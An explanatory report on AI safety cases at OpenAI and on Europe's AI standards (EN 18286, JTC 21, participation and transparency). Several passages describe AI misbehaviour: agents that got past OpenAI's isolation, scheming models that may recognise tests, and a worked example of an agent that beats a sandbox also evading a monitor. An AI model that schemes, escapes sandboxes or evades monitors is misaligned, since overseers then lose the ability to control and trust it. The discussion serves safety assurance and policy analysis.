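- **Monitoring:** software watches the agents and pauses a run if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.

Another employee would look for flaws in the case and write a dissent, which the training team would have to answer. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would each have a veto. A newly discovered security vulnerability that undermined the case would trigger plans to pause every affected run.

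These guidelines apply the safety case to the stage that Feakins and colleagues said developers neglected. However, they cover only reinforcement learning, not later use inside the company or by customers, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process the company had already introduced, along with a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. If one safety case follows a model through all three stages, OpenAI will be much closer to the older method. Separate documents for each stage could miss problems that begin in training but cause harm only after release.

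The biggest difference from the older industries is who approves the safety case. An offshore operator had to submit its case to a regulator, while at OpenAI the company's own executives hold the veto.

### Does writing a safety case make people overconfident?

People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. This confirmation bias contributed to one of the best-known failures of a safety case. In September 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had been finished only the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* of 2009 found that the safety case had missed the danger that caused the fire. The people who prepared it had largely assumed that the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for over 30 years, so they treated the case as paperwork to confirm what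 everyone believed.

Safety engineers call this "paper safety". Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI alignment, raises a related objection to AI safety cases. He thinks that writing them makes developers reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already requires collecting evidence about risks throughout development, so his objection applies only to badly made cases. That is a fair answer in principle, but the Nimrod case came from an industry with experienced safety engineers and an official standard, so knowing the correct method evidently doesn't ensure that people follow it.

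A second document arguing that the system is dangerous might help more. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", and Clymer and colleagues proposed reviewing a risk case alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases. Neither point shows that a risk case is useless when reviewers also have a safety case. OpenAI's dissent works in much the same way, though its author has the same employer as the people who want to continue the training run.

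Outside reviewers have less to lose by disagreeing. Zvi explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that on 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors whose work would complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will spend four months testing four claims: that training didn't encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. The fourth claim matters most because, if models' reasoning wouldn't reveal such attempts, a lack of recorded attempts might only mean that nobody noticed them.

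Apollo will publish its findings, and OpenAI can't remove one just because it is unfavourable. But OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence, and Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This arrangement is better than purely internal review but weaker than what a regulator with legal powers could demand. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists independent verification of safety claims and evidence before release among the gaps.

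Two other objections would remain even if reviewers were honest. One is that a safety case only covers the hazards people think of. Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, raises this worry about OpenAI's guidelines and doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants attempted misbehavior to count as an incident even if something stops it, which would give reviewers earlier evidence of hazards they had missed.

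The other objection is about culture. David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and then resigned. He argues that the company's rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care and that new rules alone won't fix this, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. A veto is worth little if its holder expects to suffer for using it. Under its guidelines, OpenAI tries to change this by judging the leaders responsible for a training run partly on safety.

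### Which methods transfer?

Most of these methods are still useful for general-purpose AI as procedures. The numbers that normally go with them are much less reliable.

| Method | Use as a procedure | Problem with the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard log | Assigns someone to deal with each known hazard | Nobody can estimate how many hazards are missing |
| Integrity levels | Match stronger safeguards to greater danger | AI developers' safety levels have no agreed failure rates |
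| Failure-free tests | Find faults and compare versions | 3/*n* needs independent, representative tests |
| Layers of protection | One layer can catch what another misses | Multiplying failure rates needs independent layers |
| Safety case | Makes assumptions open to challenge | Overall confidence is mostly a matter of judgement |

Feakins and colleagues compare safety integrity levels (SILs) with Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels, which also require stronger precautions as the danger grows. But a SIL specifies how reliable the protection must be, while the AI levels start from what a model can do. Better measurements of safeguards won't automatically close this gap. For example, OpenAI and Apollo reported that a training method cut scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, from over 10% to under 1%. The method still shouldn't be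 rated SIL 1, for which a tenfold reduction is typical, because the percentages describe behaviour in chosen test scenarios and the models may have recognised some of them as tests.

Multiplying the failure rates of layered safeguards is the clearest example of how a sound procedure can produce a false number. Robinson wants AI companies to have the redundancy of nuclear plants, and OpenAI already combines sandboxes, monitoring and other safeguards. Suppose a sandbox fails in 1 of 100 escape attempts and a monitor misses 1 in 100. If the failures are independent, 1 attempt in 10,000 will succeed unnoticed. But an agent skilled enough to beat the sandbox may also know how to avoid the monitor. If the monitor misses half of the successful escapes, the figure is 1 in 200, which is fifty times higher.

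The numbers transfer to a narrow AI component that does one job, stays the same between updates and receives a known range of inputs. A model that reads the waterworks' sensors might qualify if its tests cover rare conditions such as floods. The numbers also transfer to ordinary safety functions around an AI system, as long as the system doesn't work against them. That condition is easy to meet for a model that only sets a chlorine dose, but not for agents like those that got past OpenAI's isolation in July. OpenAI has since cut its frontier training off from the live internet, and it has teams of its strongest models try to escape. Those attempts can reveal gaps for engineers to close, but a month without an escape doesn't give a failure rate, because the next model may try something no earlier model did.

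## Why did Europe write new AI standards instead of adopting the international ones?

The EU AI Act defines risk as safety engineers do, by the probability and severity of harm. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, defines it differently. Partly for this reason, the European Commission ruled that following ISO/IEC 42001 would not satisfy the Act's rules on quality management. Europe's joint AI committee, JTC 21, wrote a new standard, EN 18286, to meet those rules.

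Europe still uses international AI standards for other purposes. According to The European Files, JTC 21 can adopt ISO and IEC texts where it considers them relevant, to keep European and international standards as close as possible. In November 2026, China's market regulator announced that the EU had adopted an international data-quality standard developed under Chinese leadership, the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reported.

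### How European product law uses standards

Since 1985, under a policy called the New Approach, the EU has limited its product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical details to harmonised standards, according to the European Commission's February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. An essential requirement names a result to achieve or a hazard to deal with. For example, the law can require that toys for small children have no parts a child could choke on, while a standard gives the size of a test cylinder that no loose part may fit into. A manufacturer that meets the requirements puts a CE mark on the toy and can sell it throughout the EU.

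*The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) explains that the AI Act applies these long-established tools to high-risk AI systems. But the Act leaves more to be settled in the standards. People already agree on what choking is, but Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which someone has to define for a loan model.

### What the Commission asked for

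The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. In September 2024 the two bodies reported significant delays. *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (European Commission, 2025) then replaced the original request with one that matched the final Act. It set a deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks later, which JTC 21 missed.

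Seven main standards cover nine of the ten areas in the request, and the tenth area is conformity assessment. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, list the seven under these numbers, where "prEN" marks a European draft:

| Subject | Article of the AI Act | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 |
| Quality of datasets | 10 | prEN 18284 |
| Bias | 10 | prEN 18283 |
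| Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12 to 14 | prEN 18229-1 |
| Accuracy and robustness | 15 | prEN 18229-2 |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 |
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 |

A separate CEN-CENELEC report, *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, will explain how the standards fit together. Following this report alone won't give anyone a presumption of conformity.

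The request allowed JTC 21 to use ISO and IEC standards, in full or in part, but only if they were compatible with the Act's purpose, approach and definitions. A harmonised standard may not contradict the Act, but it may word a definition differently if it explains the difference and states that the Act's version prevails. The request also repeated the Act's definition of risk, which made it hard to reuse a standard that defines risk differently.

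### Two meanings of risk

ISO/IEC 42001 follows ISO's general approach to management systems, in which risk is the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. The organisation chooses those objectives, and the effect can be good or bad, whereas the EU AI Act's definition of risk covers only harm.

Suppose a bank is choosing between two versions of its loan model. Version A gives a decision immediately. Version B requires more documents from borderline applicants, so it wrongly refuses fewer people, but it takes two days and some customers will go to a faster bank. The bank makes about €300 on each good loan.

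| Per year | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Good applicants wrongly refused | 400 | 100 |
| Profit lost on those applicants | €120,000 | €30,000 |
| Profit the bank expects to lose to faster rivals | €0 | €300,000 |
| Total expected loss to the bank | €120,000 | €330,000 |

If the bank's objective is profit, Version B carries more risk because its expected loss is €210,000 higher. Version A carries more risk if risk means harm to people, because it wrongly refuses four times as many applicants, while customers who leave for a faster bank can still get a loan.

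The bank could also make fair treatment one of its objectives, and ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to assess how their AI systems could affect individuals and society. A conscientious bank might therefore choose Version B under either definition. But under ISO/IEC 42001 the bank largely decides how to weigh applicants' interests against its profits, while the Act requires it to protect applicants even when that isn't profitable.

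The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, sees the same problem in international AI standards generally. It found that they tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas standards for the Act should address risks to individuals. It also wanted standards to cover the AI system as well as the organisation behind it.

When the Commission assessed ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17, it found "foundational differences" in the meaning of risk and the purpose of the management system. This was a good reason to withhold the presumption of conformity. Otherwise a bank could have followed the standard, chosen Version A because it was more profitable, and left the authorities to prove that it had broken the law.

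### What EN 18286 changed and what it kept

The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 shows how far JTC 21 moved from the international standard.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 (draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended users | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI | Organisations that provide AI systems, mainly high-risk ones |
| Main aim | Responsible management of AI in line with the organisation's objectives | Compliance with the AI Act |
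| Meaning of risk | Effect of uncertainty | Probability and severity of harm |
| Presumption of conformity with Article 17 | No | Yes, for the final version |

The draft also defines quality differently from ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management. In ISO 9001, quality includes what customers expect, while in the draft it means meeting the legal requirements. A recruitment tool could therefore fully meet the draft's definition even if employers find it slow and irritating, but not if it discriminates, however popular it is.

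Of the draft's 55 definitions, 32 still cite ISO or IEC publications as their source, although JTC 21 modified some of them. Ten come from EU laws and official guidance, seven come from JTC 21's own draft on risk management, and six have no stated source. The draft defines "performance" twice, as a "measurable result" (from ISO 9000) and as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose (from the Act). It also has clauses called "Management responsibility" and "Product realization", which are headings in ISO 13485, the quality standard for medical devices.

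The Act defines risk in nearly the same words as Guide 51, ISO and IEC's guide to writing safety standards. So the Commission was choosing between two international traditions, one from management and one from safety engineering.

For medical devices, Europe adopted ISO 13485 as EN ISO 13485, which reproduces the international text and adds annexes on how it relates to EU law. This approach would have been harder with ISO/IEC 42001 because it does not define risk in terms of harm, as ISO 13485 does. Its definition affects how an organisation plans, sets priorities and reviews its work, so a European annex listing the gaps would have had to change much of the standard. JTC 21 instead wrote its own standard and included a table matching the clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, which should help companies that already use the international standard avoid duplicating work.

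The draft of EN 18286 has no normative references, unlike the AI testing specification TS 42119-2, so ISO can't change the draft's requirements by revising one of its own documents. The Commission encouraged this by asking JTC 21 to avoid chains in which one standard requires another, which requires a third.

### Why were the standards late?

In May 2025, Hallensleben (2025), who chaired JTC 21, expected most drafts to go out for public enquiry from the third quarter of that year and most comments to be resolved by early 2026. But by then only the quality-management draft had completed its enquiry, and the other six main standards were still working drafts. Two of those six, CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026) on cybersecurity and *prEN 18229-1* (2026) on logging, were on sale as drafts by July 2026.

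People closest to the work disagree about the cause. Adam Leon Smith, a co-author of *AI Agents Under EU Law*, gives three reasons: the standards bodies had limited resources and a tight timetable for a complex subject, an unusually large and diverse committee had to reach consensus, and the EU asked for standards where no established practice existed. The Commission put more emphasis on problems inside JTC 21 and urged CEN and CENELEC to fix them. Its officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope, and how they fitted together.

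The Commission is partly responsible. It asked for standards before legislators had settled the Act's text, so JTC 21 was writing detailed rules for a law that was still changing. The Commission also told JTC 21 to reflect the "state of the art", which it defined as accepted good practice, not necessarily the latest research. If Smith is right that some subjects had no accepted practice, the committee had to invent methods and then treat them as established.

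Rejecting ISO/IEC 42001 probably wasn't the main cause, because its replacement, EN 18286, was the first standard to be finished. EN 18286 also had the most existing material to draw on, including three ISO management standards. That fits Smith's third reason, although one standard isn't much evidence.

Standards for other products have faced similar delays. Smith notes that some cybersecurity rules for radio equipment had no harmonised standards until 2025, so nearly all manufacturers had to plan for expensive outside assessments. The revision of a European cement standard has taken more than a decade. These cases suggest that the delay in AI standards is partly due to the European system as well as to AI itself.

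### Publishing without a final vote

A European standard normally goes through a public enquiry, after which the committee deals with the comments and the national members hold a formal vote. In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC approved a shortcut for JTC 21. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the enquiry on a draft was positive, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without the formal vote and deal with the comments in the next version.

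This gives experts outside the drafting group good reason to object. Suppose an expert notices during the enquiry that the cybersecurity draft would let an AI agent keep access to files it no longer needs. JTC 21 would normally have to consider the comment before the final vote. Under the shortcut, the mistake would go into the published standard if most countries supported the draft anyway. Companies would build their procedures around it, and some might then oppose the correction because changing those procedures would cost money.

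CEN and CENELEC defended the decision in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. They called it exceptional and temporary. They said the working groups would see each draft and make final comments before the enquiry, which would stay open to all national members and stakeholders. They promised to start on the next version immediately after publication.

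These safeguards help, but the enquiry is the first chance for many people outside the committee to read a complete draft. Publishing the standard without acting on their comments defeats much of the purpose of asking for them. CEN and CENELEC could have reserved the shortcut for drafts that received only minor comments and required a formal vote whenever a commenter identified a possible conflict with the Act. The Commission can still refuse to cite a flawed standard in the Official Journal, but that would take longer than correcting the draft.

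EN 18286 seems not to have used the shortcut, since the iTeh Standards catalogue lists a formal vote that closed on 11 June 2026. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, as Digital Policy Alert records. In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) called it the first harmonised standard for the Act, but it had no special legal effect until the October citation.

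Providers that follow EN 18286 now have a presumption of conformity with Article 17 (Arthur Cox, *Horizon Scanner*, 2026), but not with the Act's requirements on risk management, data, accuracy or human oversight. Under the draft, a provider has to choose and document how it will meet each of those requirements, using other cited standards if they exist and its own methods if they don't. A bank could therefore follow EN 18286 and still have to prove that its loan model is accurate enough.

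### The law waits for the standards

Companies can comply with the AI Act without harmonised standards, and the Commission can write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies fail to deliver them. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to do so but might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

Legislators postponed the duties for high-risk systems instead, in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which names the late standards as one reason. The new dates appear in National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*:

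| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have applied. Companies that prepared on time had already paid for work that their competitors could now put off for 16 months.

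The delay was defensible because, without standards, a small company would have had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy means and might have spent a lot of money on a wrong guess. But the delay also made people exposed to high-risk systems wait longer for protection, although they had no control over JTC 21's progress. Postponing only the requirements that were hardest to meet without a standard would have protected them sooner. A company can keep logs or have someone review its model's decisions without a new European standard, even if it would like more detail on how.

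The postponement also gives the standards bodies more influence than legislators intended. If legislators postpone legal duties whenever voluntary standards are late, a committee can delay those duties by failing to agree. The new law sets fixed dates, which should limit this problem unless legislators postpone those dates again.

### Does free access discourage the use of ISO texts?

ISO, IEC and their national members sell standards, and the income helps pay for their work. On 5 March 2024, in *Public.Resource.Org*, the European Court of Justice made it harder to charge for harmonised standards. Two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of some harmonised standards. The Court ruled that these standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, so there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

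In the Commission's view, this right of access applies only after it has cited a standard in the Official Journal. Anyone should therefore have been able to request EN 18286 since 14 October 2026, but not before. The ruling concerns access, so it doesn't automatically let people republish the text.

The effect on ISO depends on how much of its text a harmonised standard contains. ISO loses little from the use of its definitions in EN 18286, since people can already read them online for free. It could lose sales if Europe adopted a whole ISO standard. For example, if the Commission cited the European version of the logging standard ISO/IEC 24970, people could get the full text from the Commission instead of buying it. ISO and IEC would then have a financial reason to oppose the use of their texts as harmonised standards, or to ask Europe for compensation.

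If a free harmonised standard required users to follow an ISO standard that isn't free, they would still have to buy the ISO standard to read everything they needed for the presumption of conformity. A standard without normative references, such as the draft of EN 18286, avoids this problem.

The Commission first requested European AI standards ten months before the ruling, so the ruling can't be why Europe started writing its own. The reasons it gave for rejecting ISO/IEC 42001 also had nothing to do with copyright or price. But the ruling could still make future European AI standards less international, even where ISO's text would suit the Act well. That would be a poor reason to write a separate standard, and paying ISO for the lost sales might cost less than years of extra committee work.

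Free access to the finished text also doesn't show who argued for what. The Commission maintains that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The European Ombudsman pointed out in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had not decided whether the public interest could also justify releasing minutes and lists of participants. Seven months later, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), she asked the Commission to make the process more transparent.

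### Can product safety protect fundamental rights?

Europe rejected ISO/IEC 42001 and drew on the traditions of product safety instead of those of management standards. This was an improvement in one important way, because product safety starts with the people a product could hurt. But its methods were designed for products like toys and machines, which usually change little after sale and cause visible injuries.

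The Commission's checklist for harmonised standards reflects this origin. It calls for requirements on the design and properties of a product, not on the competence or resources of the company that makes it. Yet Article 17 covers how a provider manages its work, and the draft of EN 18286 has separate clauses on resources and competence. The Commission cited the final standard anyway, so it presumably applied this part of the checklist loosely. That was sensible, since a company without enough trained staff is unlikely to notice when its model starts producing unfair results.

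The Act's product-based approach suits AI agents less well than loan models. Nannini and colleagues note that legal scholars have criticised the Act for assuming that products are separate, their risks are stable and each company's role is clear. An agent may combine one company's model with another's software and behave differently as it gains access to new tools. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour changes in ways the provider can't trace. This may be the right result, because the provider of such an agent can't know whether it is still safe.

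Fundamental rights are a harder problem. The draft of EN 18286 includes interference with these rights in its definition of harm, so the provider has to consider how likely and how severe an interference is, as it would for an injury. But an interference can be lawful. A bank interferes with an applicant's privacy when it checks her debts, which can be justified if the check is necessary and proportionate. Estimating how often the bank makes these checks doesn't show whether it is entitled to make them.

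Product safety also allows some remaining risk, but discrimination law has no acceptable failure rate in the same sense. Version B of the loan model wrongly refuses 100 people a year. If it refused five of them because of their ethnic origin, each of the five could have a legal claim, however many other applicants the bank treated fairly.

JTC 21 tried to adapt the older method. Its draft doesn't require severity to be a number, and for rights, severity includes how many people are affected, whether any of them are children and whether the harm can be undone. The draft also suggests checking risks to rights by consulting the people affected, independent experts and the public bodies that enforce those rights. These additions are sensible, but the suggestions appear in a note and the detailed consultation procedure is in an informative annex, so a provider could follow the standard without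 using either. Requiring consultation for systems that decide on jobs, loans or benefits would bring in people who can recognise unfair treatment that the provider's own tests miss.

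## Who takes part in writing these standards, and does it change them?

A consumer group that knows about unfair lending already has the formal right to help write Europe's AI standards. To influence them, it also has to pay someone to attend, and that person has to get wording into the draft. Only some participants can vote at the end. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others.

### Who can join, and who can vote

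| | Right to join | Who pays | Influence on the text | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | Through a national member or a liaison organisation | Usually the expert's employer | Experts draft by consensus | One per national member |
| CEN and CENELEC | Through a national member; four EU-recognised bodies also take part | The employer, or partly the EU for the four bodies | Experts draft by consensus | National members, with more weight for larger countries |
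| ETSI | Organisations join directly | The organisation | Members draft | Members can vote on specifications |
| NIST | Anyone can comment; organisations can join its AI consortium | The participant | NIST decides which comments to use | None |

China and Luxembourg each have one vote in ISO, while in CEN and CENELEC Germany's vote counts for more than Malta's. Companies have no vote in either system, but one with offices in several countries can join several national committees. An expert quoted anonymously in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) had seen people from seven countries make very similar points, and then realised that "they all have the same line manager". Working groups look for consensus instead of counting votes, so having several people make the same point can matter there too.

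Participation in ETSI is more direct, because companies such as Microsoft or Huawei can join under their own names. The European Commission left ETSI out of its request for AI standards, reportedly because it thought American and Chinese companies had become dominant there.

EU law recognises four bodies that represent groups with little presence on national committees: Small Business Standards (SBS) for small firms, ANEC for consumers, ECOS for the environment, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) for workers. They can attend CEN and CENELEC meetings and argue about the text, but they can't vote. They also have no automatic place at ISO and IEC, where many European standards begin. At the end of 2023, 35% of CEN's standards were direct adoptions from ISO, and 81% of CENELEC's were from IEC. A consumer expert who can afford to attend only the European meetings may therefore join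 after others have settled the outline of a standard.

### What a seat costs

Experts or their employers typically pay for travel and hotels, and for a fee to join the national standards body. A multinational can easily afford the fee, but time is harder to find. Natalia Giorgi, who represents ETUC, said that attending the meetings and collecting her members' comments was a full-time job. Someone at another non-profit needed nine months just to get access to the documents.

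The EU pays some of these costs. According to the European Commission, its average annual grants are €1.37 million for ANEC, €833,000 for ECOS, €366,000 for ETUC and €1.65 million for SBS. These add up to about €4.2 million, but the money covers every subject on which Europe writes standards. If an expert costs €100,000 a year including travel, ETUC's grant pays for fewer than four people across all those subjects.

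A June 2025 Commission evaluation found that EU funding mostly offsets the four bodies' costs. This shows only that the grants roughly match the bodies' current work. The evaluation also found that long procedures, the cost of participation and a shortage of people who understand standards still held the bodies back.

### Who is on the European committee?

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of the people on JTC 21, their joint AI committee. So Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee or whom others described as members. It added a few names from other sources, such as conference profiles, for a total of 143 people.

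| Group | People found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the corporate representatives came from European companies, most of which had only one person on the committee. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

The sample is incomplete. The Commission said the committee had more than 200 experts, and the ITU later said more than 300. If there are 300, corporations and consultancies could make up between 26% and 78% of them, depending on who the 157 missing from the sample are. Consultants also have an obvious reason to mention the committee online, since it may bring them clients, although Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in who mentions it.

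JTC 21 surveyed its own experts in March 2025 and seemed to find the opposite. The Commission says that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half. Both figures could be right, because the answer may depend on whether a self-employed consultant counts as industry or as an independent. In Corporate Europe Observatory's sample, 62% didn't work for a corporation. Outsiders can't check, because the survey results are on an internal platform.

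The lists that some national bodies publish are better evidence, because they don't rely on LinkedIn and because national committees decide how each country votes. Corporate Europe Observatory counted their members too:

- **France (AFNOR):** industry holds more than half of the seats, academics and researchers 18%, and civil society 4%.
- **United Kingdom (BSI):** industry again holds more than half, and 2 of the 89 members come from civil society.
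- **Netherlands:** 30 of the 52 members come from industry.

Even these lists overstate how many people do the work. An officer on one national committee said that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards. Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations. The rules require them to present the position their national committee agreed, but they can still choose how forcefully to argue for it.

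### The Ombudsman's case

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. The group argued that large technology companies dominated the process and that the Commission had not required CEN and CENELEC to name the committee's members, disclose their interests or publish minutes. It wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, and wanted consultants to name their clients.

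The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025. In February 2026, the Commission replied that it couldn't release the experts' affiliations because it didn't have them. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each person. The Commission also rejected the expert-group rules, which require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest. Applying this requirement to JTC 21 would exclude every company that sells AI systems.

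This is a good argument against banning people with a conflict of interest but a weak one against disclosing the conflict, because an employee of an AI company could name her employer and keep her seat. The Commission also objected that disclosure might affect CEN and CENELEC's business model. That objection makes more sense for drafts, which they hope to sell as finished standards, than for a list of employers.

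The confidentiality rule is narrower than Corporate Europe Observatory implied. Its article quotes part of a sentence from a code of conduct, which forbids participants to reveal each other's identity or affiliation. The full sentence, which appears in the Commission's reply, applies when someone uses information that isn't in the official minutes, and it allows disclosure with consent. The rule therefore protects people who speak frankly in meetings and doesn't seem to prevent CEN and CENELEC from publishing a membership list. But one source thought he couldn't even discuss who was on the committee, and if other experts read the rule as broadly, they won't disclose the membership either.

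In April 2026 the European Ombudsman accepted that the Commission had clarified its monitoring and its efforts to include more groups. She also asked for a meeting about what legal powers the Commission had to require more transparency. Her 27 November request that the Commission improve transparency isn't legally binding, and she made it six weeks after the Commission had cited EN 18286.

### The case for industry's majority

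The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that an industry majority is a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. Companies know how AI systems are built and what they record, and they are the main users of the finished standards. A logging standard written by people who have never run a large system could require logs that nobody can store or search.

This argument is strong for logging and weaker for fundamental rights. *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023) warned that standards bodies seemed to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to interpret those rights. An engineer knows how to measure the difference between two districts' loan refusals, but has no special knowledge of how large a difference the law allows. Even on technical subjects, the need for companies' knowledge doesn't justify one company having four people on the committee.

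Companies also differ in their resources and interests. A small firm that sells one recruitment tool may have to follow the same standard as Microsoft, but it can't send experts to several countries. It may also want the opposite of what larger companies want. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, said that global companies prefer European standards to stay close to international ones, and that many participants prefer descriptions of good practice to enforceable requirements. A small firm that sells only in Europe gains little from standards that match international ones, and precise requirements could save it from paying a lawyer to interpret vague ones.

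The laboratories that build the most capable models may also be missing from JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory names Microsoft, IBM, Amazon, Google, Intel, Oracle, Qualcomm and Huawei among the companies on the committee, but not OpenAI or Anthropic, though it doesn't name every company. Their absence would make sense, because the committee writes standards for high-risk uses such as hiring, while developers of general-purpose models have the code of practice. Those developers discussed the code's contents with its chairs in dedicated workshops that other groups could not attend. But a committee that writes tests for AI agents lacks useful knowledge if none of its members has seen an agent escape from a test.

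### China's growing role

The United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024) has the most detailed figures on participation by country, drawn from more than two decades of annual reports, web pages and other institutional records. China has become the most active participant across ISO and IEC, and the number of leadership positions it holds in their technical committees has grown 5- to 17-fold, depending on the measure. Participation by some Western countries, including the United States, has stayed flat or fallen.

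The centre then compared each country's role with estimates of how much innovation it produces. For example, if a country produces a fifth of the world's inventions and its share of committee posts rises from 1% to 10%, that share has grown tenfold but is still only half of what one might expect. The centre found that China's rise mostly reflects its economic growth and innovation, and that European countries in particular have a larger role than their innovation would suggest. It saw no sign yet that any country had captured either organisation, though it thought this could happen.

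Some of the concern is about how China achieved this. The Chinese state has offered companies tax credits or subsidies based on how many experts they send or how many proposals they submit. This rewards quantity, so a rising number of proposals might be a poor measure of their quality. The centre advises the United States and Australia to make sure that work on international standards qualifies for research tax credits, a milder version of the same policy.

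These figures cover ISO and IEC as a whole, including subjects such as logistics, so they don't show how much influence China has over AI standards. Counting by country can also hide the role of companies. SC 42, the joint AI subcommittee, has an American secretariat, but in early 2025 its chair was a vice-president in Huawei's research arm. In JTC 21, a Microsoft employee headed the Irish delegation.

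### Has anyone's presence changed a text?

Attendance figures don't show whether a standard would have been different with other participants. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the few civil-society experts on JTC 21 are very active and believe they have improved the protection of rights, but it gives no example of a clause they changed. The Commission's reply describes their posts, meetings and grants but gives no example either. Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, said their impact could be judged only after the votes.

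The dispute over the definition of risk comes closest to showing that who takes part changes a standard. According to an expert who sat on both committees, nobody in SC 42 challenged ISO's definition until JTC 21 had to apply it to a law. Consumer and labour groups had little presence in SC 42, which suggests that their absence shaped the international text. But JTC 21 also had different instructions. The AI Act defines risk as harm, so any committee would have had trouble keeping the ISO definition, whoever its members were. The comparison can't separate the effect of the people from the effect of the law, and it rests on one anonymous source.

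The quality-management standard shows the limits of corporate influence. An editor from Microsoft worked on both ISO/IEC 42001 and the corresponding project in JTC 21. Large American companies, according to the same expert, pushed for Europe to adopt the international text. They had many of the advantages that critics worry about but did not succeed. JTC 21 went through the standard line by line and departed from it where the Act required.

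The Commission probably influenced this result more than any committee member did. It told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was involved much more than usual, and it has seven officials registered as observers. These officials can't vote and don't draft, but the Commission can refuse to cite a finished standard, and no consumer group or union has a comparable power.

Other participants without a vote have influenced texts by bringing something the committee could use, as the OECD did with its incident-reporting fields and MLCommons with its benchmarks. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standards work, explained that this works because drafting often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions, so a company that already has an internal policy can submit it and set the terms of the discussion.

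Most civil-society groups arrive with objections to a text, which is a weaker position. ETUC commented on the Commission's draft request for AI standards in 2022 (CEN-CENELEC, *ETUC's position on the draft standardization request*). The later request requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have helped small firms and societal groups take part. ETUC's comments may have contributed to this requirement, but they might have made no difference, because EU law already required annual reports on the same subject.

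It is also unclear who was responsible for the advice in the draft of EN 18286 on consulting the people an AI system affects. It is the sort of advice a union or consumer expert would propose, and SBS, which represents small firms, led the working group responsible for the standard. Minutes or ballot comments could show whether someone proposed making consultation a requirement and lost, which is the best reason for publishing them. The United States Studies Centre likewise recommends that ISO and IEC publish more about votes and who submits proposals.

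### Do the remedies work?

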